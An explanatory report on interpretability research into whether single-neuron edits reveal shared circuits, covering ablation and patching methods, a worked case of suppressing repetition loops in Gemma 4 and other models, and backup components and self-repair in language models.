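# Single-neuron edits in language models: shared circuits or model-specific levers

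## Neurons, edits and circuits

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such a network by the computations inside it. They can sometimes change a model's behaviour by altering one internal unit and leaving the other hundreds of thousands alone. For instance, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) stopped one of Google's Gemma 4 models from repeating itself on a set of list-writing prompts by reversing the effect of a single neuron (*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*).

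Such a result has two possible explanations. The neuron may be part of a mechanism that produces the behaviour in this model and in others, or it may be one of many places where an edit happens to be enough to change the behaviour, and only in this model. Telling these apart requires some background, starting with how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes its scores.

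### The residual stream and the neuron

A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers. At each token position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on one position at a time. Each block reads the current vector, computes something, and adds its result back. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, follow earlier work in describing the stream as a shared communication channel. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum, where $i$ counts the layers:

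$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \text{attention}^{(i)} + \text{MLP}^{(i)}$$

Because blocks add to the stream, the output of an early layer can influence any later one directly. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

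The neurons sit in the hidden layer inside the MLP block. For a given token position, each neuron $n$ has an activation $a_n$, a single number that depends on the input. It also has an output direction $v_n$, a vector that training has fixed. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed that the block's whole output splits into one term per neuron (leaving out bias terms):

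$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is therefore its activation $a_n$ times its output direction $v_n$. The input determines the size and sign of $a_n$ but does not change $v_n$. In the gated MLPs of recent models, $a_n = \phi(g_n \cdot x)(u_n \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the input, $g_n$ and $u_n$ are the neuron's reading weights, and $\phi$ is a smooth function that passes large positive values and holds large negative ones near zero. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be too.

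The comparison at the end determines how a term $a_n v_n$ affects the output. If $e_t$ is the stored vector for token $t$, the neuron directly adds $a_n (e_t \cdot v_n)$ to that token's logit, apart from a rescaling step that most models apply first. One output direction that Geva and colleagues examined in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, raises the scores of "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". But their annotators could attach a recognisable concept to only 37% of the top-scoring tokens of the GPT-2 directions they sampled, against 16% for random vectors, and many neurons serve several unrelated functions. The smallest GPT-2 has about 36,000 neurons, and the five models that Li and Subramani studied, with two to four billion parameters, each have between 229,376 and 350,208.

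### The logit margin

To say how much an edit matters one needs a measure of the behaviour. The most common in this literature is the logit margin. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, defines it for a correct next token $c$ and a chosen alternative $w$ as

$$m = \text{logit}(c) - \text{logit}(w)$$

Suppose a two-step question about *The Lion King* has Simba as its intermediate step and Scar as its answer. Then $c$ is the first token of "Scar" and $w$ is the first token of "Simba". The ratio of their probabilities is $e^m$, so a margin of 3 makes the correct token about 20 times as probable as the alternative. At a margin of zero the two are equally probable, and below zero the alternative is more probable.

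The margin suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum, so each component adds or subtracts a roughly fixed amount. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that probabilities change less evenly. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They also warn that the margin can shrink because the correct answer's logit fell, because the alternative's rose, or because the edit damaged the model generally and flattened all its preferences, so they advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

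### Kinds of edit

A sparse edit changes only the activation or weights of one neuron or a very small set of neurons. For example, a neuron might have activation 2 and add 0.5 to the margin per unit of activation, counting both its direct effect on the logits and its effect through later layers. It then contributes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to the margin. If the margin before the edit is 3 and the neuron's effect stays proportional to its activation, the usual edits give the following results.

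| Edit | The neuron's term becomes | Value in the example | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a v$ | activation 2 | 3 |
| Zero ablation | $0$ | activation 0 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | $\bar{a} v$, with $\bar{a}$ the average activation over a reference set of inputs | average 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Resampling | $a(x') v$, with $x'$ a different input | activation 1.5 on $x'$ | 2.75 |
| Activation patching | $a(s) v$, with $s$ a source input chosen for the contrast | activation −1 on $s$ | 1.5 |
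| Scaling | $\alpha a v$, with $\alpha$ positive | $\alpha = 3$ | 5 |
| Sign inversion | $\alpha a v$, with $\alpha$ negative | $\alpha = -1$ | 1 |

In this example, sign inversion reduces the margin by twice as much as zero ablation, because it removes the neuron's contribution of 1 and then subtracts another 1. Zero ablation and mean ablation also differ considerably, because the neuron is active on most inputs and its average activation is close to its current value. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the model.

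Activation patching needs a little more explanation, since what it tests depends on the source. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these techniques for non-experts, sets it out in three runs. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in" for comparison, and then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one stored activation written over the original. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. With a different source the same operation asks a different question. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, would locate where the model represents the language of the text, while the landmark stays the same. Zero ablation cannot make this separation, because it removes whatever the neuron was carrying.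 (Names vary in the literature: "resample ablation", "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" often refer to patching or a close relative of it.)

All of these edits can be made during a run. The researcher overwrites the activation and lets the later layers continue, leaving the model unchanged for later runs. The edit can be limited to a single position, as when Yavuz intervenes only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. A permanent edit changes the model's weights instead. Lazaridis and colleagues multiply a neuron's output direction $v$ by a constant $\alpha$, which may be zero, a fraction, a number above one or a negative number. This has the same effect as multiplying the activation $a$ by $\alpha$, so zero ablation, scaling and sign inversion all have exact permanent versions. Resampling and patching do not, because the value they write in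 comes from another input each time.

A weight edit acts on every token the model processes, including the tokens it has just generated, which are fed back as input. A small shift at one position can therefore grow or fade over a long answer. Measuring the margin for one next token gives little indication of which will happen, so Lazaridis and colleagues chose their edits by looking at complete generated answers.

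### Finding candidates

With a few hundred thousand neurons, testing each one by a separate run is slow. Researchers usually rank them first with an attribution score, which estimates each neuron's effect from the slope of the margin at the current activation:

$$\text{score} = a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The derivative measures how fast the margin changes with a small change in the activation. Multiplying it by $a$ estimates how much margin is lost when the activation is set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. For the neuron in the table the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, exactly what zero ablation removed. For patching, the multiplier is the difference between the present activation and the one from the source, here $2 - (-1) = 3$, so the estimated loss is 1.5. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of all neurons. The same method works for outcomes other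 than the margin. Lazaridis and colleagues used the log-probability of the token that the model was repeating, with the sign reversed so that a positive score marks a neuron that suppresses the repetition.

The estimate is exact only where the margin changes linearly with the neuron's activation. Suppose a second neuron, in a later layer, stays at zero while the first is active and adds 0.7 to the margin once the first reaches zero. The slope at activation 2 does not reflect this, so the score remains 1, although the measured loss from zero ablation is only 0.3. Backup components of this sort do occur in real models, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that first-order estimates are sometimes poor. More elaborate scores average the slope over several points between the two activations. The usual safeguard is to treat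 the ranking as a shortlist. In experiments on two-step questions, Yavuz took the 300 neurons with the highest estimates and then carried out the actual edit on each.

A shortlist of the best of several hundred candidates, chosen on a handful of prompts, will also tend to include some that did well on those prompts by luck.

### Levers and circuits

In this report, a component is a lever if altering it changes a behaviour, whether or not the unedited model uses it to produce that behaviour. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that researchers claim carries out the computation behind the behaviour.

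In a heated room, for example, the thermostat, boiler and radiators are the circuit that keeps the temperature at 20 degrees. Opening a window reliably cools this room and most others, but a closed window takes no part in regulating the temperature, so studying windows would not reveal how the heating works. Switching off the boiler also cools the room, but the boiler is part of the circuit. The drop in temperature alone does not show whether the lever used was part of the circuit.

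Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of a small circuit in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". Zeroing that neuron stops the completion. We can add to their example a second neuron that is inactive on this prompt and whose output direction lowers the logit of "Prize". Writing a large activation into it would also stop the completion, so both neurons are levers for the same behaviour, although only the first is part of the circuit.

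Definitions of a circuit vary in strictness. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation, with individual units as nodes and causal influences between them as edges. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a looser usage, in which a circuit is a collection of components responsible for a behaviour, not necessarily the smallest. Under the stricter definition, a list of effective neurons is not a circuit, because it omits what influences them and what they influence. Yavuz edits groups of twelve neurons and does not claim to have recovered the connections between them.

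### Six claims

Suppose, then, that a researcher has edited one neuron and the behaviour has changed on the inputs used to find it. The path from that observation to a universal circuit runs through six claims, each more ambitious than the last:

1. The edit also works on inputs that played no part in choosing it.
2. The neuron takes part in the computation by which the unedited model produces the behaviour.
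3. It belongs to a traced circuit, with known inputs and known effects on later components.
4. That circuit is the only one in the model that can account for the behaviour.
5. The circuit serves this behaviour and not many others.
6. Separately trained models have the same circuit.

Each claim on the list needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. An edit can work on every new input even if the neuron plays no part in the behaviour in the unedited model. A neuron that does take part may supply something that any answer requires, such as a nearly constant offset, and showing that it matters does not reveal what it receives or passes on. Tracing those connections yields one circuit but may miss another set of components that can do the same work. Even a circuit that is the only route to a behaviour may also be used for many others. Li and Subramani similarly argue that testing whether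 a circuit is necessary and sufficient does not establish whether the same components recur across examples of a task or whether they are specific to it. Evidence that a circuit meets all these conditions in one model does not show that it would do so in a model trained from different random weights.

The claims are ordered by ambition more than by strict logic. A circuit that serves many behaviours could still recur in every model, and two models could share a circuit even if each has others as well. Each claim therefore needs its own test, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses about components as conclusions before running such tests.

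The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's neurons, together with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes, so neuron number 3,513 in one model has no reason to correspond to number 3,513 in another. If an edit needs different neurons in different models, those neurons may or may not do the same job.

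## A worked case: one neuron and repetition loops in Gemma 4

The first of the six claims, that an edit also works on inputs that played no part in choosing it, can be harder to establish than it sounds. The repetition study by Lazaridis and colleagues at the company EdgeRunner AI shows this, because they tested the same single-neuron edit on inputs used to choose it and on inputs that were not, and published both results. They worked with four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, which were the small E2B and E4B, the larger 31B, and 26B, a large model with a different internal design. Hiraoka and Inui had already found in *Repetition Neurons* (2024) that deactivating certain neurons makes repeated tokens less probable. Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the models' weights and judged the changes by complete answers.

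### The failure and the detector

Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in loops when they write long factual lists. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase until it reaches its length limit. In a soft loop, the numbering continues correctly but the model repeats the same entry. When asked for the 88 official constellations, for example, E2B wrote a mostly correct list up to number 47, Virgo, and then gave "Volans" for all 41 remaining entries.

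The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. This reduces loops in several cases, but it also lowers the scores of tokens that a text needs to repeat. With the penalty set to 1.30, E4B ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task. At least 20 of those 22 contained invented code, such as "writable!" in place of a real command that the model had already used.

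To look for a more targeted remedy, the researchers wrote eight list prompts, on topics including the episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon, the constellations and the noble gases. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds, which fix the random choices made during sampling, both with and without "thinking" (reasoning that the model writes before its answer). This gave 128 answers per model, each up to 1,536 tokens long. They used these answers, which we call the selection set, to choose their edits.

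A program classified an answer as a tight loop if it ended with the exact same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, and as a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines were identical, ignoring numbering, capitals and spacing. In a blinded human check of 81 outputs, about 12% of the answers the program flagged were not loops, and it missed about 18% of the real ones. One kind of false alarm came from 31B, which sometimes ended its reasoning about constellations with "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)" to check that it had covered the alphabet, and then wrote a complete and correct list. An answer that the program doesn't flag may still be wrong or unfinished.

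### From a recorded loop to candidate edits

For each model, Lazaridis and colleagues started from one recorded answer that reliably looped. They zeroed the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and measured the change in the probability of the next loop token. This pointed to layer 18 in E4B and layer 36 in 31B. In E2B, when the model was about to repeat "Scorpius", the word's first token had a probability of 0.99997. This fell to 0.017 when they zeroed layer 13's MLP block, to almost zero when they zeroed layer 14's attention block, and to 0.002 when they zeroed layer 15's MLP block. No other layer had much effect.

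The researchers then ranked the neurons within a candidate layer by their attribution scores for the loop token, summed over token positions, to separate neurons that promote the loop from neurons that suppress it. They tried zeroing, shrinking, enlarging or inverting the highest-ranked neurons in the weights, and generated complete answers to see which edits reduced the loops.

In E2B, this last step led to a different layer than the first. Zeroing loop-promoting neurons in layer 15 made matters worse, because the model got stuck on a different constellation. After trying layers 8 to 20, the researchers chose layer 10, where ablation had shown almost no effect, so the best place to edit was not where the loop token was produced.

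The 26B model needed a different kind of search because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has a shared MLP and 128 small MLPs called routed experts, and a router selects eight of these experts for each token. The researchers compared how often the router selected each expert before and during a loop. In a single recorded answer, three experts went from being selected for under 6% of tokens before the loop to over 60% during it.

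### Four models, four edits

The table gives the edit that the researchers selected for each model and its effect on the selection set.

| Model | Components changed | Operation | Loops in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 of 215,040 neurons, in layers 10 and 12 | one multiplied by −0.8, the other by 3 | 13 → 0 |
| E4B | 3 of 430,080 neurons, in layer 18 | zeroed | 14 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 of 1,290,240 neurons, in layer 36 | zeroed | 14 → 1 |
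| 26B | 3 of 3,840 routed experts, in layers 21 and 22 | zeroed | 10 → 3 |

The 31B edit is so much larger partly because stopping the loops required zeroing different neurons for different prompts. On the *Firefly* prompt the model tended to get stuck on the title "The Message", and on the *Wire* prompt on "The Detail". With thinking enabled, the unedited model looped in 13 of 64 answers. When the researchers zeroed only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts, 9 to 11 loops remained. When they zeroed the top 1,000 for *Firefly* together with the top 100 for *The Wire*, no loops remained. The two lists shared only 38 neurons, so the total is 1,062 rather than 1,100. The neurons common to both prompts were the worst targets tried, which suggests that no single small set of neurons causes every loop in this model.

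The selection set also gave little basis for choosing one edit in E2B, because five edits, changing between one and six neurons, all reduced loops on that set to zero. The researchers chose the two-neuron version over the one-neuron version because it lowered standard benchmark scores less, with a worst drop of 0.74 percentage points compared with 2.6.

### The single neuron in E2B

The one-neuron edit multiplies the output direction of neuron 3513 in layer 10 by −1, which reduces loops on the selection set from 13 in 128 to none. This result gave the preprint's first version its title, *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), and the abstract of that version began with the answer "Yes".

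Zeroing did not work as well as inversion. When the researchers zeroed the three neurons in layer 10 that most strongly promoted the loop, including neuron 3513, 4 of 128 answers still looped. Those four got stuck on different constellations, which suggests that other neurons in the layer can sustain a loop when the strongest are zeroed. Inverting neuron 3513 can stop those loops too, because its reversed effect can cancel what the other neurons contribute.

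An example with invented numbers shows how zeroing neurons differs from inverting one. Suppose a loop forms whenever the layer's total contribution towards it exceeds 1. Suppose also that the strongest neuron contributes 3, the next two contribute 0.5 each, and the rest of the layer contributes 2, for a total of 6. Zeroing the top three leaves 2, which is still enough for a loop. Inverting only the strongest gives $-3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 0$, so the loop doesn't form.

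In the real model, zeroing neuron 3513 at one loop position changes the probability of the loop word by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues attribute the neuron's influence to small pushes that add up over hundreds of tokens and gradually steer the answer into the loop. This fits what they saw, but they did not measure how the other neurons took over. Inversion also outperformed zeroing by only four answers in the selection set. Since both edits ran on the same prompts and seeds, an exact paired test applies and gives p = 0.125, so chance could account for the difference.

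A larger problem is that 12 of the 13 original loops were answers to the constellations prompt. The other was an answer to the *Firefly* prompt, and the remaining six prompts never made E2B loop. The drop from 13 to 0 therefore mostly means that the edit stopped one prompt from causing loops on the eight seeds used to choose the edit.

The researchers then froze the edit and ran it on six prompts and eight seeds that they had not used to select it, again in both modes. This held-out set has 96 answers, and each answer from the edited model can be compared with the unedited model's answer to the same prompt and seed.

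| One-neuron edit in E2B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loops on the selection set | 13 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Loops on the held-out set | 6 of 96 | 4 of 96 |
| Held-out answers that ended naturally | 90 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| Average number of different list items, held-out | 50.38 | 45.79 |

The edit resolved five of the six held-out loops but introduced three new ones. An exact McNemar test on these eight changed answers gives p = 0.727, meaning that an edit equally likely to remove a loop and to create one would produce a split at least this uneven about 73% of the time.

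The fall in natural endings is also a warning. An answer ends naturally when the model stops by itself instead of reaching the length limit. After the edit, 15 answers reached the limit and at most 4 of them were loops, so at least 11 reached it without any repetition that the detector recognised, compared with at most 6 before the edit.

The edit may still work on new inputs. The held-out test had only six loops to remove, so the edit would have had to remove all six and introduce none to reach the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. The perfect score on the selection set doesn't make up for this, because the search selected for a perfect score on those same 128 answers. The researchers write that the held-out result "does not provide strong evidence of held-out generalization" for this edit.

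### The four selected edits on new prompts

The evidence is better for the selected edits taken together, using the two-neuron version for E2B. Across the four models, held-out loops fell from 46 in 384 answers to 12 in 384. Most of the improvement came from E4B and 31B. Of the 46 original loops, 18 were in E4B, 6 in E2B, and 22 in the two larger models.

This is a sizeable fall, but four of the six held-out prompts are paraphrases of selection-set prompts about *Firefly*, *The Wire*, the constellations and Pokémon. The other two ask for the U.S. states and the chemical elements, and the researchers included them to check that the edits left good behaviour alone. The test therefore shows that the edits still work with new wording and new random seeds. It is much weaker evidence about a list of rivers or kings, where the model might get stuck on other words and through other neurons, as 31B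 did on *The Wire* compared with *Firefly*.

The number of prompts also limits how much the 384 answers can prove. Eight answers to one prompt differ only in their random seeds, so they tend to succeed or fail together, as E2B's answers about constellations did. The uncertainty is therefore better judged by prompt than by answer. If all four paraphrased prompts improved for any one model and the other two stayed the same, a simple sign test over prompts would give p = 0.125, even if the edit had removed dozens of loops.

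An edit might also reduce loops merely because it disturbs the model, and any similar disturbance would do. To check this, Lazaridis and colleagues made five matched random controls for each model, applying the same operation to the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers. The results varied by model:

- In E4B, the selected edit stood out from the random ones both with and without thinking.
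- In 31B, it stood out with thinking enabled, the mode in which nearly all of that model's loops on the selection set had occurred.
- In E2B, it stood out without thinking. With thinking enabled, the unedited model had no held-out loops, so no edit could have shown an advantage.
- In 26B, the controls did not distinguish the selected experts from random ones.

The fall in loops in 26B is therefore not evidence that those three experts have a special connection to looping, even though the router selected them much more often during a loop. The E2B controls match the two-neuron edit, so they do not support the single-neuron claim. With only five controls, an edit no better than the controls would beat all of them about one time in six by chance, so clear evidence requires beating them all by a wide margin.

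### Rankings that change from one loop to the next

The researchers had built each ranking from very few recorded answers, so they checked whether another recording would have led them to the same neurons. They captured six reproducible loops per model and repeated the analysis on each. The layer with the strongest ablation effect never matched the one they originally selected.

The neuron rankings were also unstable, even between loops on the same prompt. The rank correlation between two recordings averaged 0.056 for E4B and 0.122 for 31B, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged 0.097 for E4B and 0.205 for 31B. This is more than chance would give, since a layer has thousands of neurons, so the scores are not pure noise. But most of the top 100 would have been different if the researchers had recorded a different loop.

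Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that attribution is good only for generating candidates, and that the evidence for an edit has to come from complete answers and held-out comparisons. The three E4B neurons came from an unstable ranking, but editing them still reduced loops on new seeds and worked better than editing random neurons. An unreliable search can therefore find an effective edit without showing that the neurons it found are the ones responsible for loops in general.

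### What happens when the model stops looping

At 1,536 tokens, the detector can also miss a failure that no longer takes the form of exact repetition. When the researchers allowed the two larger models 4,096 or 8,192 tokens with thinking enabled, many answers fell into what they call doom looping. The model uses thousands of tokens correcting itself about a fact it cannot settle, such as the title of the sixth episode of *The Wire*. It proposes a title, rejects it, writes that it will start again, and proposes the same title. Sometimes this ends in exact repetition, which the detector catches, but often the model keeps rephrasing until it runs out of tokens, and the detector finds nothing.

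An earlier version of the preprint counted the outcomes of 48 such answers for each model:

| Model | Tight loops | Endless self-correction | All doom looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, unedited | 24 | 6 | 32 |
| 31B, edited | 10 | 26 | 38 |
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| 26B, edited | 6 | 29 | 39 |

The totals also include a few soft loops. Both edits look successful if only tight loops are counted, but they made the model slightly less likely to recover. Adding a mild repetition penalty of 1.15 to the edited models reduced the totals to 26 and 16. In the two smaller models, the edits still worked at the longer lengths, and no doom looping appeared.

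Some of the fall from 46 to 12 in the pooled held-out result may also come from answers that still failed but were no longer counted as loops, because an answer cut off while correcting itself counts as loop-free. Even at the shorter limit, 31B finished only about 3 of 24 answers to the prompts most prone to doom looping, with or without the edit.

The edit to 31B also had a side effect. On the constellations prompt with 4,096 tokens, the unedited model completed the list on five of eight seeds, using the alphabetical check described above. The edited model completed it on only one seed, and on the other seven it skipped the check and went into doom looping.

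The researchers also looked for a separate mechanism behind doom looping in 26B by masking experts that were active when the model wrote phrases such as "Let's try again". This removed the late tight loops but caused tight loops on five of eight seeds for the Pokémon prompt, where there had been none. They suspect these experts help check facts in general. They also suspect doom looping starts from missing knowledge, but say their experiments do not establish its cause.

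### Two other model families

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried the approach on Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, from Liquid AI. Because Gemma's list prompts might not cause loops in these models, they searched a large collection of other prompts for ones that did. They found 200 looping answers among 1,782 from Qwen and 27 among 4,992 from LFM. The neuron rankings were even less stable than in Gemma, with average rank correlations of 0.024 for Qwen and 0.004 for LFM.

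The comparison method was a form of training developed by Liquid AI. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method that finds the exact token that begins a loop and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives at that position. Liquid AI reports that looping fell from 10.2% to 1.4% of answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts on an early checkpoint of another of its models.

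The final edit for Qwen inverts 100 neurons in layer 12. The researchers tested it on 400 prompts that they had not used to select the edit or train the comparison models, which is a much stronger test than the paraphrases in the Gemma study. They counted loops with their own detector and with Liquid AI's, which also catches longer stretches of repeated text. GSM8K, in the last column, is a set of school math problems.

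| Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, the study's detector | Loops, Liquid AI's detector | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74 of 400 | 181 of 400 | 0.882 |
| 100 neurons inverted | 42 | 104 | 0.952 |
| Preference training, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 0.898 |
| Preference training, full pass | 23 | 26 | 0.154 |

The sparse edit resolved 56 loops and introduced 24, by the study's own detector (p = 0.00045). Preference training removed every detected loop when stopped at the right moment, but a full pass ruined the model's ability to do mathematics.

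Neither method reliably produced finished answers. By Liquid AI's detector, the sparse edit removed the repetition from 111 of the 181 answers, but 54 of those still ran to the limit. The early-stopped training removed it from all 181, but 113 still ran to the limit. The training also did not reduce the number of loops on Gemma's E4B, where zeroing three neurons had worked well. It resolved four held-out loops and created four others, leaving the total at 18 in 96.

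The LFM result is too small to support a strong conclusion. Zeroing 100 neurons in layer 14 reduced held-out loops from 4 in 9 to 1 in 9 (p = 0.25), but one of five random edits did just as well. The zeroing also lowered the score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers treat the result as a sign that a sparse edit is feasible in this model and make no claim about where its loops come from.

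The same search procedure carried over between the six models: record a loop, rank the components, try several edits on complete answers, and test the chosen one on fresh inputs. The resulting edit was different in each model. The number of components ranged from two neurons to more than a thousand, and the edits that worked best were inversions in some models and zeroing in others. In 26B, the components weren't neurons in the sense used here. These differences do not rule out a common mechanism. The searches could return different neurons even within a single model, so we would expect them to return different neurons across models whether or not the models share a mechanism. According to the abstract of the revised preprint, this kind of editing can suppress specific repetition failures but "does not identify a universal loop circuit".

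## Sufficient, necessary, and actually used

In Gemma's E2B model, inverting one neuron stopped the repetition loops on one prompt, although zeroing the same neuron at a loop position changed almost nothing. So an edit to a neuron can stop a behaviour even if the model barely needs that neuron. Reports of successful edits often run together three properties that come apart in cases like this one. For an answer that a model gives when its logit margin is positive, we can write each as a claim about what would happen if a researcher intervened:

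- An edit is sufficient if making it would cause the model to give the answer where it otherwise would not, or to stop giving it where it otherwise would.
- A component is necessary if the model would no longer give the answer once a researcher removed the component and let everything else respond.
- The unedited model uses a component if removing it would lower the margin while every component that is silent in the unedited run stays silent and the others respond as usual.

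The condition about silent components excludes anything that becomes active only because of the removal.

### A miniature model

Suppose a tiny model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Let $p$ be 1 if the prompt contains "Nobel" and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ do the same for "Peace". The margin for "Prize" is

$$m = -1 + A + B - D + I$$

The main neuron $A$ equals $2pq$. The backup neuron $B$ equals $2pq$ when $A$ is 0, and is 0 otherwise. The disruptive neuron $D$ is 3 when the guard neuron $G$ is 0, and is 0 otherwise. On every prompt, $G$ is 1 and the idle neuron $I$ is 0. On "Nobel Peace" the margin is $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the model answers "Prize". On a prompt with neither word, the margin is $-1$.

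| Component | Can an edit to it produce "Prize" on a prompt with neither word? | Does removing it stop "Prize" on "Nobel Peace"? | Does the unedited model use it on "Nobel Peace"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word detector $p$ | No, because $q$ is still 0 | Yes, the margin falls to −1 | Yes |
| Main neuron $A$ | Yes, writing in 2 gives a margin of 1 | No, $B$ takes over and the margin stays at 1 | Yes, with $B$ kept silent the margin falls to −1 |
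| Guard $G$ | No | Yes, $D$ switches on and the margin falls to −2 | No, with $D$ kept silent the margin stays at 1 |
| Idle neuron $I$ | Yes, writing in 2 gives a margin of 1 | No | No |

None of the three properties implies either of the others. An edit to $I$ is sufficient to produce the answer, although $I$ is neither necessary nor used. The detector $p$ is necessary and used, but no edit to $p$ alone can produce the answer. The model uses $A$, although $A$ is not necessary. It does not use $G$, even though $G$ is necessary.

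Sufficiency and necessity overlap only when the edit is zeroing. If zeroing a neuron stops a behaviour, the same observation shows that the edit is sufficient to stop it and that the neuron is necessary for it. This doesn't hold for other edits. Inverting $A$ sets it to −2, which leaves $B$ inactive and gives a margin of −3, so inversion stops the answer even though zeroing $A$ does not.

One might object that the model does use the guard, to keep $D$ quiet. The philosopher Ned Hall discusses cases with this structure in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) and argues that "cause" covers two relations, since an effect can depend on something or be produced with its help. The answer depends on $G$ without $G$ helping to produce it, whereas $A$ produces the answer but the backup keeps the answer from depending on $A$.

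### Components that the model can replace

Trained models have backup components too. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses the right name to end a sentence, such as "Mary" when Mary and John have gone shopping together and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that did little until the researchers ablated the heads that normally supplied the name. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues gave this behaviour its name and measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts.

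The researchers compared two quantities for each layer. The direct effect is the change in the top token's logit when they replace one layer's output and hold all other layers at their original outputs. The total effect is the change when later layers' outputs can also change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also deprives later layers of information. For example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and some later MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

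This model was trained without dropout, so something else must be the cause. Dropout was usually suspected because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages redundancy.

A small total effect has two possible explanations, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy output $y = x + f$, where $x$ copies an input $u$. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always 0. Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ if $x$ is removed, so the output is always $u$. Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but $x$ produces the output only under self-repair. The two can be distinguished by checking whether $f$ is already active in the unedited run. In a real model this is often a matter of degree, since later layers may increase or decrease an existing contribution.

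Self-repair also occurs when researchers remove a single attention head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes overcompensated, doing better without the head.

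Some of this repair needs no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head often shortens the vector, and the smaller factor $S'$ then enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a direct effect that falls by 0.5, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Rescaling alone therefore repairs 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and stop when the head is removed. These neurons differ from prompt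 to prompt.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later found a related kind of cancellation in unedited models. In five of seven open model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. The strength of the correction depends on the strength of the earlier contribution, so removing a contribution should also remove some of its correction. Ablating a layer can therefore have a smaller effect than its output would suggest, even if no backup component becomes active. This can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern of correction.

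These experiments removed or compared whole layers and attention heads, so their percentages don't carry over to single neurons. They do show that an ablation without effect is weak evidence that the unedited model ignores a component. (Backups also differ from the case that Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, in which several circuits for one task coexist in an undamaged model.)

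### Routes that the model does not normally use

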